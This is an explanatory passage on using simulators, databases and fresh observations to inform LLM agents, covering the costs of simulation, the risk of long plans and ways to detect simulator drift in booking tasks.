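Song and Cai's experiments with language models give much weaker support than their proof does. On 194 tool-use tasks, giving the agent a list of cause-and-effect links between the tools raised the number of successes from 7 (3.6%) to 11 (5.7%). In ALFWorld, success was not clearly related to how many of the listed links were correct. In a retail test, the links made agents perform worse until the prompt also reminded them to focus on the user's main goal. As with Qian and colleagues' simulator, giving an agent correct information did not ensure that the agent used it.

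### Choosing a source and catching drift

A simulator is only one way to supply missing information, and the right source depends on what the agent needs to know. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a driver about to change lanes. A simulator may generate futures in which the blind spot is empty, but the driver first needs to know whether a car is there now.

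| What the agent needs to know | Source | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present fact that others can change | Fresh observation | Whether seat 15C is free | It changes again before the agent acts |
| A stable fact, or what the agent has already done | Database | Passport numbers, completed purchases | The entry is wrong or out of date |
| The result of an action not yet taken | Simulator | Whether cancelling the outward flight also cancels the return | The simulator has a wrong rule or starts from a wrong state |

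A simulator can also use the other two sources. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a language model looks up the stored state and rules, tries an action's effects on a copy of the state, and submits its prediction for validation. In one of the reported settings, if validation fails, the system discards the proposed effects but keeps the proposed text. An agent could then read that it holds a seat when the stored state contains no hold.

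Simulation is most worthwhile before actions that the agent can't undo. Suppose 10% of an agent's purchases are wrong, and simulating each purchase first catches 80% of these but also delays 10% of the correct ones, and each delay costs £2. If a wrong purchase costs £40, simulation saves an average of £3.20 per purchase and costs 18p in delays, plus the price of running it. If the agent can return the item for £1, simulation saves only 8p and isn't worth running.

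Plans should also be short unless the simulator is very accurate. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) reports a simulator that predicted the next observation correctly 82% of the time on office tasks and 41% of the time on tasks with everyday apps. Even at 82%, ten independent predictions in a row would all be correct only 14% of the time. The agent should therefore observe the real environment after each action and restart the simulation from there.

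Those observations also show whether the simulator has *drifted*, meaning that its predictions no longer fit because the environment has changed. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses this idea for controllers whose world models predict internal numerical states. It measures the distance between the predicted state and the state inferred from the latest observation, and makes the controller more cautious as the distance grows. For a booking agent, the comparison should cover the facts that affect decisions, such as prices, holds and whether an action succeeded, and ignore differences in wording.

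A single mismatch is weak evidence of a problem. If a simulator normally gets such facts wrong 5% of the time, four or more mismatches in 20 actions would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so four is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. The builder can then look for the cause by refreshing the agent's record of the state and repeating the prediction. If the prediction is now right, the record was out of date. If it is still wrong, the site's rules may have changed, and the agent should ask the user before any irreversible action until someone has updated the simulator.

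This check covers only the actions the agent takes. If nobody has asked for a refund, a simulator may pass the check on hundreds of bookings even though its refund rules are a year old. The builder should also try rare and expensive actions on a test copy of the site, including those the agent avoids because of the simulator's predictions.
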